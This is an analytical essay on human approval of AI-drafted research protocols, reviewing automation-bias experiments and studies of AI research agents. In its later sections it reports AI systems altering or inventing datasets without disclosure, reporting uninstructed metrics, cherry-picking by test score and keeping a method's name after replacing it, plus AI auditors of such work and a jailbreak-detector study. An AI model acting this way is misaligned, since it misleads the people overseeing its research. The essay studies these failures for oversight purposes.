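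The ratings can't show whether the AI or the human reviewers were right, because nobody planted flaws in the plans or carried them out to compare the results. The AI reviewers may have seen real strengths that the people missed. But their preference was strongest for clarity and resource planning, at more than a point on each. It was roughly 0.6 to 0.75 points for the fit between methods and goal, where the human reviewers slightly preferred the human-written plans (3.72 versus 3.46). That last difference is small compared with the variation between projects, but this criterion comes closest to measuring whether a study will answer its question.

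The human reviewers were not fully blind either. They correctly identified 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human-written ones, often because an AI-written plan looked "too clean" or had unrealistic round-number timelines. A reviewer who recognises an AI-written plan may mark it down out of dislike or be impressed that a machine produced it, and readers can't separate these reactions from judgements of the plan using the average scores.

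Results also varied widely between projects, despite the overall tie. The human reviewers preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight, and the AI-written plans did best where the human plan was weak. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the human plan's score and the AI plans' lead over it. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a low score for the human plan automatically increases the lead. But the tie still depends on how much effort the human planners made, and one of their plans scored only 2.4.

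These reviewers saw four plans for every project, so if one plan used an unsuitable method, another might have shown them a better one. They still often disagreed with one another. Most approvers have no other plans to compare with an AI-written one, and a full protocol contains many more choices than a one-page plan.

### Ideas before and after someone carried them out

Ratings of a plan become more informative when someone carries it out. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which expert reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, though somewhat less feasible. Si, Hashimoto and Yang, who ran that experiment, followed it up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page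 paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Scores for the AI-generated ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This closed the gap reviewers had seen between the original ideas, and the human ideas ended up ahead on many measures. The researchers received their ideas at random, so differences in their skill probably don't explain the result.

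The AI-generated ideas' scores may have fallen further partly because they started higher, since unusually high scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). Regression alone would not put the human ideas ahead, but with only 43 projects, a small reversal could be chance. The safest reading is that experts who judged the ideas on paper overestimated the AI-generated ones relative to the human ones. If approvers do the same, they will approve some AI-written protocols that they would have rejected if they had known how the work would go.

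This experiment can reveal problems that no reader would spot just by reading, such as a method that sounds promising but has little effect. It is worse at exposing a design that makes a method look better than it is. For example, if someone ran the invented deception study with only the untuned baseline, a reviewer of the finished paper might well be impressed.

### Testing for an alternative that isn't there

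There is a little evidence on whether reviewers question the assumptions behind a study that looks sound. Arthur's *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ* examined the published reviews of 12 articles and rated how well the review process dealt with "study errors" and "mental model errors". Study errors are statistical and methodological problems within a study, while mental model errors are mistakes in the beliefs behind it, such as a doubtful diagnostic category or an unsuitable outcome measure. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 4.5 for study errors and 2 for mental model errors.

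This fits the idea that reviewers more readily look for errors within a study's framing than question the framing itself. But the study was preliminary, and Arthur, its only author, rated how aware the reviewers and editors seemed to be without knowing which errors the articles contained. His high rating for study errors is also hard to reconcile with the planted-error experiments, where reviewers found less than a third of the major errors in the first paper. An experiment with a known answer would be more convincing.

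Such an experiment would need a protocol with no visible errors and one choice that is known to change the result. The re-post study would work. The experimenter could show one group of scientists only the version that predicts whether a post reaches 10 re-posts, and count how many ask about predicting the number of re-posts instead. A second group would see both versions and choose one. Suppose 70% of the second group chose to predict the number, but only 10% of the first group asked about it. Then most scientists in the first group would probably have approved a study they would not have chosen.

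## Experiments on automation bias in people who check AI output

Reviewers can miss flaws in human-written documents too, so researchers who study automation bias ask whether people do worse when they see a machine's answer than when they don't. Recent experiments report rates of accepting wrong machine output from 4% to 69%, but much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted.

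### What counts as an error

The clearest evidence comes from recording a person's judgment before and after they see the machine's advice.

| First judgment | Machine's advice | Final judgment | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation, a kind of commission error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-use, or algorithm aversion |
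| Not recorded | Wrong | Wrong | Commission error |
| Not recorded | No warning of a real problem | Problem missed | Omission error |

In a negative consultation, the person answered correctly before seeing the machine's answer, which shows that they could get it right on their own. If researchers record only the final judgment, they need a comparison group that works without the machine to tell whether the machine misled people or the task was too hard.

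All of these measures track accuracy rather than control. Someone who accepts every recommendation unread from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95%. An approver who did that with protocols would be rubber-stamping them, but the experiments would record an error only when the system was wrong.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. The model was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

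An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to the right side. Although more of these switches were wrong than right, the experts' estimates became more accurate on average because many improved without crossing 25%. Without a time limit, for example, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7.

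The 7% is hard to interpret as a risk. The 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so no harmful reversal was possible. The rate among the remaining estimates must be higher. But no group judged the images twice without the AI. An expert who said 27% the first time might have said 23% two weeks later anyway, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

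The experts rarely had to adopt the AI's answer outright for it to affect theirs. Rosbach and colleagues describe the final estimate as a weighted average:

final = (1 − *w*) × own first estimate + *w* × AI's estimate.

The statistical model gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44, where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means copying it, and gave the expert's own estimate a weight of 0.55. With equal weights, an expert who first said 30% and then saw an AI estimate of 10% would settle on 20%, which is below the threshold.

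Moving halfway towards advice is often sensible, since averaging two independent estimates tends to reduce error. More worryingly, the experts also moved towards the AI's inaccurate estimates, although less far. A ten-second countdown raised the weight they gave the AI's estimates from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points.

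An approver could shift her own estimate towards a proposed sample size in this way. Two metrics are harder to average, so she will usually have to accept the one in the draft or replace it.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

Training might protect people from following bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The groups were similar in age, and everyone had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using a guide to its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

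On the easier trials, where the guide was enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of them. When Kahn and colleagues counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, background in AI and other differences, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

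The cadets' training in AI and in high-stakes decisions may explain the gap, though Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. The groups also took part at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and differed in skill. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice, and five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill to adjust for.

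The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers told them the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they told them it was still being tested (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and a good test record is usually worth heeding. But the researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately from the description, so here the description gave no information about whether the advice was right. An approver could similarly check a protocol less carefully because the developer has tested the drafting system extensively, even if none of the tests covered the choice of metric.

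### When correcting takes effort

Amending a draft usually takes more effort than approving it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a small version of this difference with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure "according to the AI", and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures, and the other half also had to correct them.

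Beck and colleagues scored the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures. Workers who had to enter the right value made fewer corrections because the extra effort made them less willing to intervene. They let more errors through but also changed fewer figures that were already correct. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis.

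Entering a number takes little effort, particularly when the right number is often in the same table. Correcting a protocol can be a much larger burden, even if an AI system does the rewriting, because the corrected study may be much bigger. In the invented deception study, adding the well-prompted baseline would make the study about fifty times as large, so the approver might decide that the untuned baseline was good enough after all.

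The workers' success also depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A number that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

Anyone who compares the figure with the table can see the first two errors. Spotting the third requires understanding what the figure is supposed to measure, so it is closer to the problem of a badly chosen metric. But the 31% seems to come largely from one difficult table. Beck and colleagues also had no group do the task without AI suggestions, so they can't tell how many workers would have made the same mistake alone.

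Another table suggests that lack of knowledge mattered more than deference to the AI. The AI's figure was correct, but confirming it required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers judged it correctly. Most rejected it, although simply trusting the AI would have given them the right answer.

Two changes that might have made people check more carefully had no clear effect: a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers, and making the AI's first three figures all wrong instead of all right. Workers who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors through. But scepticism was not randomly assigned, so sceptical workers may also have differed in some other way that helped them check.

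### Lighter editing of fluent text

How well a protocol reads may affect how much an approver changes. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computer science, most of them students, to edit abstracts of published papers for an imaginary conference. Some received the original abstracts and others versions by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Each person edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of them, chosen at random.

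People who did not know the source changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI-written abstracts than in the human-written ones. They also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable, and edited readable abstracts less. Participants with doctorates, however, edited the AI text more heavily than the human text.

Telling people whether a human or an AI wrote an abstract didn't make them edit AI text more. They edited an average of 245 characters without this information and 211 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. They also edited human-written abstracts less, with the average falling from 310 characters to 248, and the gap between human and AI text was no longer statistically significant. So labeling a protocol as AI-written may not be enough to make an approver examine it more closely.

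The lighter editing may have been justified. When the editors had not known the source, reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones. Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, so they could not measure whether people missed mistakes. The amount of editing would also be a poor measure of control over a protocol. An approver could rewrite two pages of background without affecting the result, or change what the study measures by replacing "reaches 10 re-posts" with "number of re-posts".

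### Do experts have this problem?

Reviews of the field don't agree on how common automation bias is. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, report that nine studies found it and four did not, though their list of nine includes one study twice. They suggest that much of the disagreement comes from who took part. Several of the studies that found the bias used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence.

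On this reading, automation bias comes partly from asking people to do tasks they neither know nor care about, so a scientist approving a protocol in her own field should be fairly safe from it. The newer experiments give some support for the role of knowledge. Pathologists with more experience relied less on the AI, and participants with doctorates made more changes to AI-written abstracts. The support for the role of motivation is weaker, since the bonus Beck and colleagues offered did not improve accuracy. They think their workers may already have been trying hard, but note that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win.

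The pathologists are the best evidence for the opposite reading, that experts are vulnerable too. They reversed correct judgments on a routine task from their own profession. Rosbach and colleagues cite an earlier review of medical studies in which harmful reversals occurred in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. No patient's treatment depended on the pathologists' answers, so a defender of the first reading could discount their errors. But they had the same experience they bring to real cases, and it did not prevent the reversals.

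Both readings can be partly right, because expertise can reduce the bias without eliminating it. The kind of task matters too. Ziadeh and Knoche separate diagnosis, where most of the relevant information is available, from prediction, where some of it is missing. They report that most of the studies that found the bias involved prediction. Approving a protocol is partly prediction, because the approver has to judge how informative a study will be before there is any data. None of the studies in their count that they classify by task had experts making predictions, so the survey offers little direct evidence about experts who approve protocols.

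### People who trust the machine too little

Some people ignore good advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make under-use far more common than automation bias, but the figure is probably too high. With 702 people, five easier trials each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice. They report 1,592, close to that total, so they seem to have included trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

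Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams and failing on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave participants reason to bid exactly what that chance was worth to them.

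| Failures seen, out of ten | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| Three | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| Five | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less as the failures increased, but their bids fell much less than the expected reward did, and they undervalued the best tool most. Ordinary caution may explain part of the gap. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted they would do as well as the examples.

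An approver can also rely too little on an AI system. Suppose the system proposes counting re-posts as the outcome, and she replaces the count with a threshold of 10 because earlier papers used a threshold. If she understood both options, she has kept control of the study but made it less informative. An experiment that measured only accuracy would score her choice as a failure, even though she did not rubber-stamp the draft.

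### From short tasks to protocols

None of these experiments involved approving a research protocol. Their tasks had known answers, which an experimenter could reveal within minutes. A protocol has no known answer to check against, so its approver may wait months for a result, and a badly chosen metric can make that result look like a success when it isn't.

This difference should make misplaced trust last longer. Participants in the diagram experiment saw each failure and lowered their bids. The workers checking emissions figures had to spot the AI's early errors themselves, and those errors didn't change how well they checked later figures. Protocol approvers are more like the emissions workers. Lack of feedback can also preserve unjustified distrust, so it doesn't always push people towards approval.

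As AI systems get better at drafting protocols, their remaining errors could become harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. Some of this difference may reflect the reasonable decline in checking that Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. Even a reasonable decline would leave approvers least prepared for the rare draft with a serious flaw.

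Protocols are also more complicated than most of the experimental tasks. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people depend more on AI as the number of variables increases, and studies commonly treat twelve variables as highly complex. A full protocol can easily contain more than twelve choices. People also tend to rely on AI most in ambiguous cases, and consequential choices are often ambiguous because more than one option is defensible. Ziadeh and Knoche also describe customisation bias, in which people over-trust an output because they believe it reflects their own knowledge or input. An approver who supplied the question and a page of instructions could easily make this mistake.

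Even a low error rate per choice can add up. If a draft contains five bad choices and the approver has an independent 8.3% chance (the cadets' adjusted rate) of accepting each one, she has about a 35% chance of accepting at least one. At the public's rate of 18.2%, the chance would be about 63%. Real protocols may have fewer bad choices, and the rates will differ, but one bad choice can spoil a study.

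An AI-written protocol also gives reasons for its choices, but none of these experiments tested how professionals respond to wrong advice backed by a language model's written arguments. The pathologists were shown example images and marks on the detected cells as explanations, and still made harmful reversals. Written reasons could help a reviewer spot a weak choice by making its assumptions explicit, or they could make the choice more persuasive.

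Other differences favour the protocol approver. She can take an afternoon instead of ten seconds, ask a colleague, question the drafter or request a pilot. She usually knows the field and may have to spend months on the study, which gives her a much better reason to check than a small bonus. She may also have decided what she wants to measure before she opens the draft. These advantages should reduce commission errors, provided she uses the time and isn't approving many drafts in one morning.

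They do less about omission errors, which these experiments did not measure. In the aircraft task, for instance, participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so Kahn and colleagues could not test what people miss when a system gives no warning. Ziadeh and Knoche describe tired users who look only at what an AI system has highlighted. With a protocol, even someone who reads all the material may not find the better metric there, as in the re-post study.

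## What AI research systems decide when they design studies

Some AI systems now plan a study, run it and write the paper. Because all of this happens on a computer, researchers can compare the person's request, the written plan and what the system did. Usually a person chooses the subject and the AI system chooses most of the datasets, baselines and metrics. Some of the system's decisions never appear in the plan.

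### Choosing the subject

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning studies from the first idea to the finished paper. After a user names a subfield, the system proposes hypotheses with an experimental plan for each, discards ideas too close to published work, and carries out the rest. In one trial, the team gave it the theme of a conference workshop and submitted three of its papers. One scored above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, although the workshop accepted 70% of submissions.

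The team did not edit the papers or the code, but they picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They judged whether the idea fitted the workshop's theme, whether the code ran and did what the idea described, and whether the paper was formatted correctly. None of these criteria covered whether the metric or baseline suited the question. The team could reject a study at several points, but they did not use this power to control its design. Yamada and colleagues say that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers along with others, at greater cost.

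A person who chooses only the subject can still have a lot of influence. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, describes a research agent that writes its own questions and picks one to study. Fujimura revised its instructions over 13 development runs. Three consecutive runs used the same AI model:

| What the instructions said about the subject | Candidate questions | Study the agent chose |
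|---|---|---|
| Computer science, for researchers and practitioners in the field | 11 of 15 about computer systems | Ranking documents in a search system |
| The same | 9 of 15 about computer systems | Savings from storing intermediate results |
| Any field, with a hint about using open data on societal problems | 14 of 15 about societal problems | Monitoring drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals |

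The first two runs had produced no candidates about societal problems. Fujimura changed other parts of the instructions at the same time and classified the candidates without an independent check, so the paper calls these runs observations, not controlled comparisons. Even so, the shift was so large that the hint probably explains much of it.

The instructions also seem to have influenced the subject by accident. In the second of these runs, seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. The instructions had limited the agent's resources in similar ways, and Fujimura thinks the agent took its topics from these working conditions. Someone who sets a storage limit to save disk space would not expect it to affect the study's subject.

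### Writing the plan

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe the closest match to a person approving an AI-written protocol. They built a system of six AI agents, gave the coding to a separate AI tool and tried to take four machine-learning ideas from conception to a finished paper. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for AI-written research, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. They estimate that AI did at least 95% of that paper's experimental design, including the plans, baselines and metrics, and say the human role was "limited to high-level approval".

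The paper tested a way to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. The detector sends the same prompt several times and measures how much the meaning of the answers varies, which is called semantic entropy. The AI system had proposed that a jailbreak would put the model in conflict with its training and make its answers inconsistent. In the experiments, the detector missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts and did worse than simpler methods.

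Part of this failure comes from the choice of outcome. According to the paper's abstract, 73% to 97% of the misses came from models that consistently refused the harmful request, so their answers barely varied. These misses count as failures if the detector is meant to catch attempted attacks. But the original idea was to flag a conversation before a harmful answer reached the user, and in these cases the model gave no harmful answer.

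Suppose the detector misses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, and the model consistently refused 72 of those 90. Counting all the prompts gives a miss rate of 90%. Leaving out the 72 refusals gives 18 misses in 28, or 64%. The detector does badly either way, but its miss rate depends heavily on whether the refused prompts are counted, and an approver could easily overlook that decision. Trehan and Chopra summarise reviews by one person and three AI systems, and none of the weaknesses they list concerns this decision. The human reviewer did object that the study had compared the detector mostly with simple baselines, which an approver could have pointed out before the experiment ran.

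Design problems also contributed to two of the failed attempts. In one, the AI system planned to test a method for avoiding dangerous moves in a simple simulated world. The experiment could not show whether the new method was better than the baseline, because the world was so easy that both avoided every disaster. In the other, the system planned to train the baseline on a fixed set of recorded data, although that baseline has to learn by acting and observing the results. Trehan and Chopra had asked outside experts about both ideas before going ahead. The experts judged them worth pursuing and raised some technical concerns, but they were commenting on the ideas, not the detailed experimental plans.

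Four attempts are too few to show how common such problems are, and the AI models dated from 2025. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger sample and somewhat newer models. Seven language models received the task, related work and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers, but not the experiments, which they had to plan. Another AI model compared each plan with the original experiments and scored each of six parts of the plan out of five.

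The plans averaged 14.81 points out of 30. They scored higher for their choice of experiments than for their choice of datasets, baselines and metrics. The best model overall, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 4.62 out of five for its supplementary analyses and 2.01 for its datasets. Every model averaged below three for datasets, baselines and metrics. Web access made no significant difference for five of the seven models, and GPT-5.2's total fell from 18.22 to 16.77 with it.

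These scores partly measure agreement with the original researchers, so a model could lose points for picking a different but equally good dataset. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested. The low scores therefore don't prove that the models chose badly, but they do suggest that an AI-written plan can contain a convincing list of experiments while its datasets, baselines and metrics differ from the ones specialists chose. Checking that every expected experiment is there would not reveal these differences.

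A structured procedure helped somewhat. When the researchers had the models choose datasets and baselines before planning the experiments, with search tools and explicit rules, GPT-5.2's total rose to 20.47. It still scored 12.43 out of 15 for planning and only 8.04 for datasets, baselines and metrics.

### When a second model criticises the plan

After the development runs, Fujimura froze the instructions and reported five complete runs, in which no person gave the agent research advice. The agent spent 33 to 72 minutes choosing each question and several more hours on each study. It wrote 77 candidate questions in all. Four of the five studies used numerical summaries of satellite images as data. Fujimura's instructions required a recent technology with public outputs and a public source of correct answers, which left few options.

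Before choosing, the agent sent its top five candidates to a different AI model for criticism. The critic never changed which question the agent chose, but in every run it changed what the study compared or measured:

- In a study of tree cover, the agent had planned to judge the satellite summaries by how smoothly they changed over time. It switched to counting false alarms and missed changes in later years.
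- In a study of crop diversity, it replaced a computer-classified map with farmers' own declarations. If the same map had served to adjust the method and to check it, errors in the map would have gone unnoticed.
- In a study of wetlands, it made the main comparison whether satellite data added anything to a strong baseline of terrain and water maps.

The metric in the tree-cover plan changed after the criticism, so which metric an approver approved would depend on when she saw the plan. She might not be able to tell from either version that there was another.

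The agent wholly or partly adopted 89 of the critic's 119 points, about 75%, compared with 36% for the clinical researchers in the Gates Foundation's programme. AI drafters may take advice more readily, but the critic's points covered all five candidates, including four that the agent was about to drop, and accepting criticism of a study that will never run has no consequences.

Fujimura did not run the studies without the critic, so there is no way to tell whether the changes improved the results. The five runs are also a small sample from a single author, who counted the pilot run as one of the five after seeing three of the later results. An AI system drafted the paper from the project's records, and only AI models have evaluated the studies. The records are good evidence that a second model can change important choices in a plan, but much weaker evidence that it improves them.

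### Reasons that the plan leaves out

A protocol may state a choice plainly without giving the reason for it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested how two research systems from 2025, Agent Laboratory and an earlier version of The AI Scientist, made such choices. They invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepted or rejected. For example, a rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

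The researchers made 20 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for this task and asked each system to pick four. The benchmarks ranged from easy to very hard, but their names were random letters and their order changed in every run. In half the runs, the systems also saw an invented "best published score" for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

| Behaviour | With published scores | Without published scores |
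|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list | 82.4% of runs | 79.6% of runs |
| The AI Scientist picked from the easiest of five levels | 47.1% of choices | 18.0% of choices |

There are 4,845 ways to choose four benchmarks from 20, so chance can't explain Agent Laboratory's pattern of choices. The AI Scientist chose fairly evenly when it had no published scores, but favoured benchmarks with high scores when it saw them. This preference means the study would provide less evidence about difficult cases. The AI Scientist may not have been trying to make its own method look better, because a high published score is harder to beat.

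Either habit would produce a protocol that lists four benchmarks. The approver could check that all four existed and suited the task, and she would find nothing wrong. She would need to see the other 16 to discover that these four had simply been at the top of a list. The AI Scientist often gave her even less information. When scores were available, only 350 of its 1,000 plans named any benchmarks, although the prompt had asked for them.

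Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems chose between two equally good metrics. One weighted rows by how many kinds of shape they contained, and the other by how many colours. Suppose a method classifies two rows, one with a single kind of shape and one with four, and gets only the second right. Its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but its shape-weighted accuracy is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

The researchers then added errors to the test data that lowered one of the metrics, to see whether the systems would report only the other. They found no sign that the systems did this deliberately. But the order of the metrics in the instructions mattered. Agent Laboratory used only the shape metric in all 20 runs when it was listed first, and used both metrics in 17 of 20 runs when the colour metric was listed first. An approver who wrote those instructions would have influenced the choice of metric by the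 order in which she listed them.

### Changes after the plan

Approval covers the written plan, but a system that also runs the study has many chances to depart from it. Luo and colleagues detected such departures by giving wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test items, so that even a method that had worked out the hidden rule could expect to score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported scores of 97% or more in four of its 20 runs.

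The system had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, which was quicker, but it had not cheated by looking at the test answers. The researchers found these changes to the data in seven of the 40 runs across the two systems. Neither of the two papers from Agent Laboratory's affected runs mentioned the change, and The AI Scientist's papers sometimes left it out too. Someone who had approved the full dataset could read the finished paper and believe that the system had used it.

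In 16 of its 40 runs in the metrics test, The AI Scientist reported neither of the two metrics that a person had named in its instructions and used others, including some it devised itself. So an approver who insists on a particular metric still has to check that the study used it.

Both systems also tended to select results by their test scores, which can make a method look better than it is. Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions of a method on validation data and keep separate test data for a single final check. Luo and colleagues took sets of five completed attempts at a study and reversed their test scores, so that the attempt with the best validation score had the worst test score. The AI Scientist chose that attempt 82% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%.

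Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time. On a test of 1,000 items, with independent errors, the highest of the five scores will be about 1.7 percentage points too high on average. A system that picks the method with the highest score and reports only that score will show an improvement that doesn't exist. The protocol may not mention this step, because the software scores the methods automatically.

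Trehan and Chopra saw larger departures when the work became difficult. One plan combined two published techniques, including a tree search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves. After an hour, the training had completed less than 1% of its steps. The AI coding tool then replaced the tree search with a simpler, standard method but kept the old name. Another AI agent noticed the mismatch when it evaluated the results. An approver who read only the plan and the name of the method would have thought the study had tested the original idea.

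The jailbreak study began with the hypothesis that semantic entropy would beat a simple baseline by at least 0.1 in area under the curve. After the first experiment went badly, an AI agent redirected the project to investigate the failure. The failed experiment had already suggested one of the agent's new hypotheses, that the detector does worse than simple baselines on the same benchmark. Researchers often learn from failures this way. The follow-up may have been more useful than the original study, but approval of the first protocol could not count as approval of the second.

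Luo and colleagues' results may not apply to newer systems. Fujimura's evaluation runs used AI models from 2026, and an AI reviewer that reran all five first drafts reproduced their numbers. The problems it found were mostly in how the drafts presented the results. In the wetlands study, randomly shuffled satellite data produced changes as large as the real data did. The agent had written a rule in advance that it would qualify its claim if this happened, but it didn't follow the rule in the draft's abstract. After the review, the agent revised its main result, writing that it had not established any benefit from the satellite data.

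This is less serious than inventing a dataset, since the reviewer could still find the planned control in the records. But Fujimura's runs differed from Luo and colleagues' test in that nobody had built traps into the tasks and the agent had instructions to keep detailed records.

### How much the finished paper reveals

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an AI auditor detected four problems: poor choice of benchmarks, use of test data in training, misuse of metrics and selection by test score. They assembled 200 cases for each problem, half with it and half without. For problems that seldom or never occurred naturally, they altered existing projects to create examples.

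| What the auditor could read | Cases classified correctly | Problems detected | False alarms among sound cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper alone | 51% | 47% | 44% |
| The paper, activity logs and code | 74% | 78% | 30% |

With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as chance. Access to the logs and code helped a great deal, but the auditor still missed more than a fifth of the problems and wrongly flagged nearly a third of the sound studies. A human expert or a newer model might do better with either set of documents, but someone reading only the paper still couldn't learn about a rejected attempt that the paper didn't mention.

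A protocol approver could read a log of how the AI system wrote the plan, even though there are no experiment logs yet. In the benchmark test, Agent Laboratory chose its benchmarks before running any experiments and did not change them later. A log of the planning would at least have contained the full list of 20 benchmarks.

### Reports from inside AI companies

The largest users of AI research systems are probably the companies that build them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. That evidence is self-reported, so outsiders mostly can't check it.

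OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says that people still set the priorities, choose which findings to follow up, and make the final decisions about expanding, pausing or releasing a system. The report does not say who usually chooses the baseline or the metric, which happens between those stages, although a task is well defined only if someone has settled at least part of what counts as success.

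OpenAI classified its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce. But the amount of text is a poor measure of influence over a study, because an agent can choose a metric in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to calculate it. OpenAI's categories also separate deciding what to work on from designing the research, so an agent could do very little of the first and still make many choices about design.

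The company also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. This is better evidence that people stay involved during the work. But an intervention could mean replacing the metric or correcting a file name, and the figure doesn't separate the two. The figure also comes from an AI classifier and leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

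By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If its researchers only checked the agents' work, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of it. They have other work to do, so the real figure must be much lower. A researcher doesn't need to watch every minute of a long calculation, and some agents check other agents. Still, people can't examine all this work as closely as they would their own.

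The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude, the company's AI model, produces more code. This suggests that people are still reviewing the code and not just approving it without checking, but it also gives the company a reason to make review faster or to need less of it. Review of research protocols could come under the same pressure if AI systems write them faster than people can read them, although a protocol is much shorter than the code for a study.

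### What reaches the approver

In these systems, how much an approver knows about a choice depends on when the system makes it and whether anyone records it.

| Choice | Who usually makes it | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Research area and priorities | A person | Everything, if she set them herself |
| Specific question | A person or the AI system | The question, but often not the other candidates |
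| Datasets, baselines and metrics | The AI system, unless a person names them | The choice, but often not the alternatives or the real reason |
| Smaller datasets, simpler methods and new hypotheses during the study | The AI system | Nothing at the time of approval |
| Which attempt to report | Often an automatic score inside the software | Nothing, unless the protocol contains a rule for it |
| Whether to publish, continue or use the result | A person | The result, after the other choices have shaped it |

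Most of this evidence comes from machine learning, where one system can write a plan and run it with no one else involved. In a laboratory where people carry out the protocol, a technician would probably notice if half the samples were missing or the method had changed. The technician would be much less likely to notice that the drafter had picked the first four items on a list, because the instructions would be the same whether or not the drafter had compared all 20.

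## Ways to keep approval meaningful, and how well each has been tested

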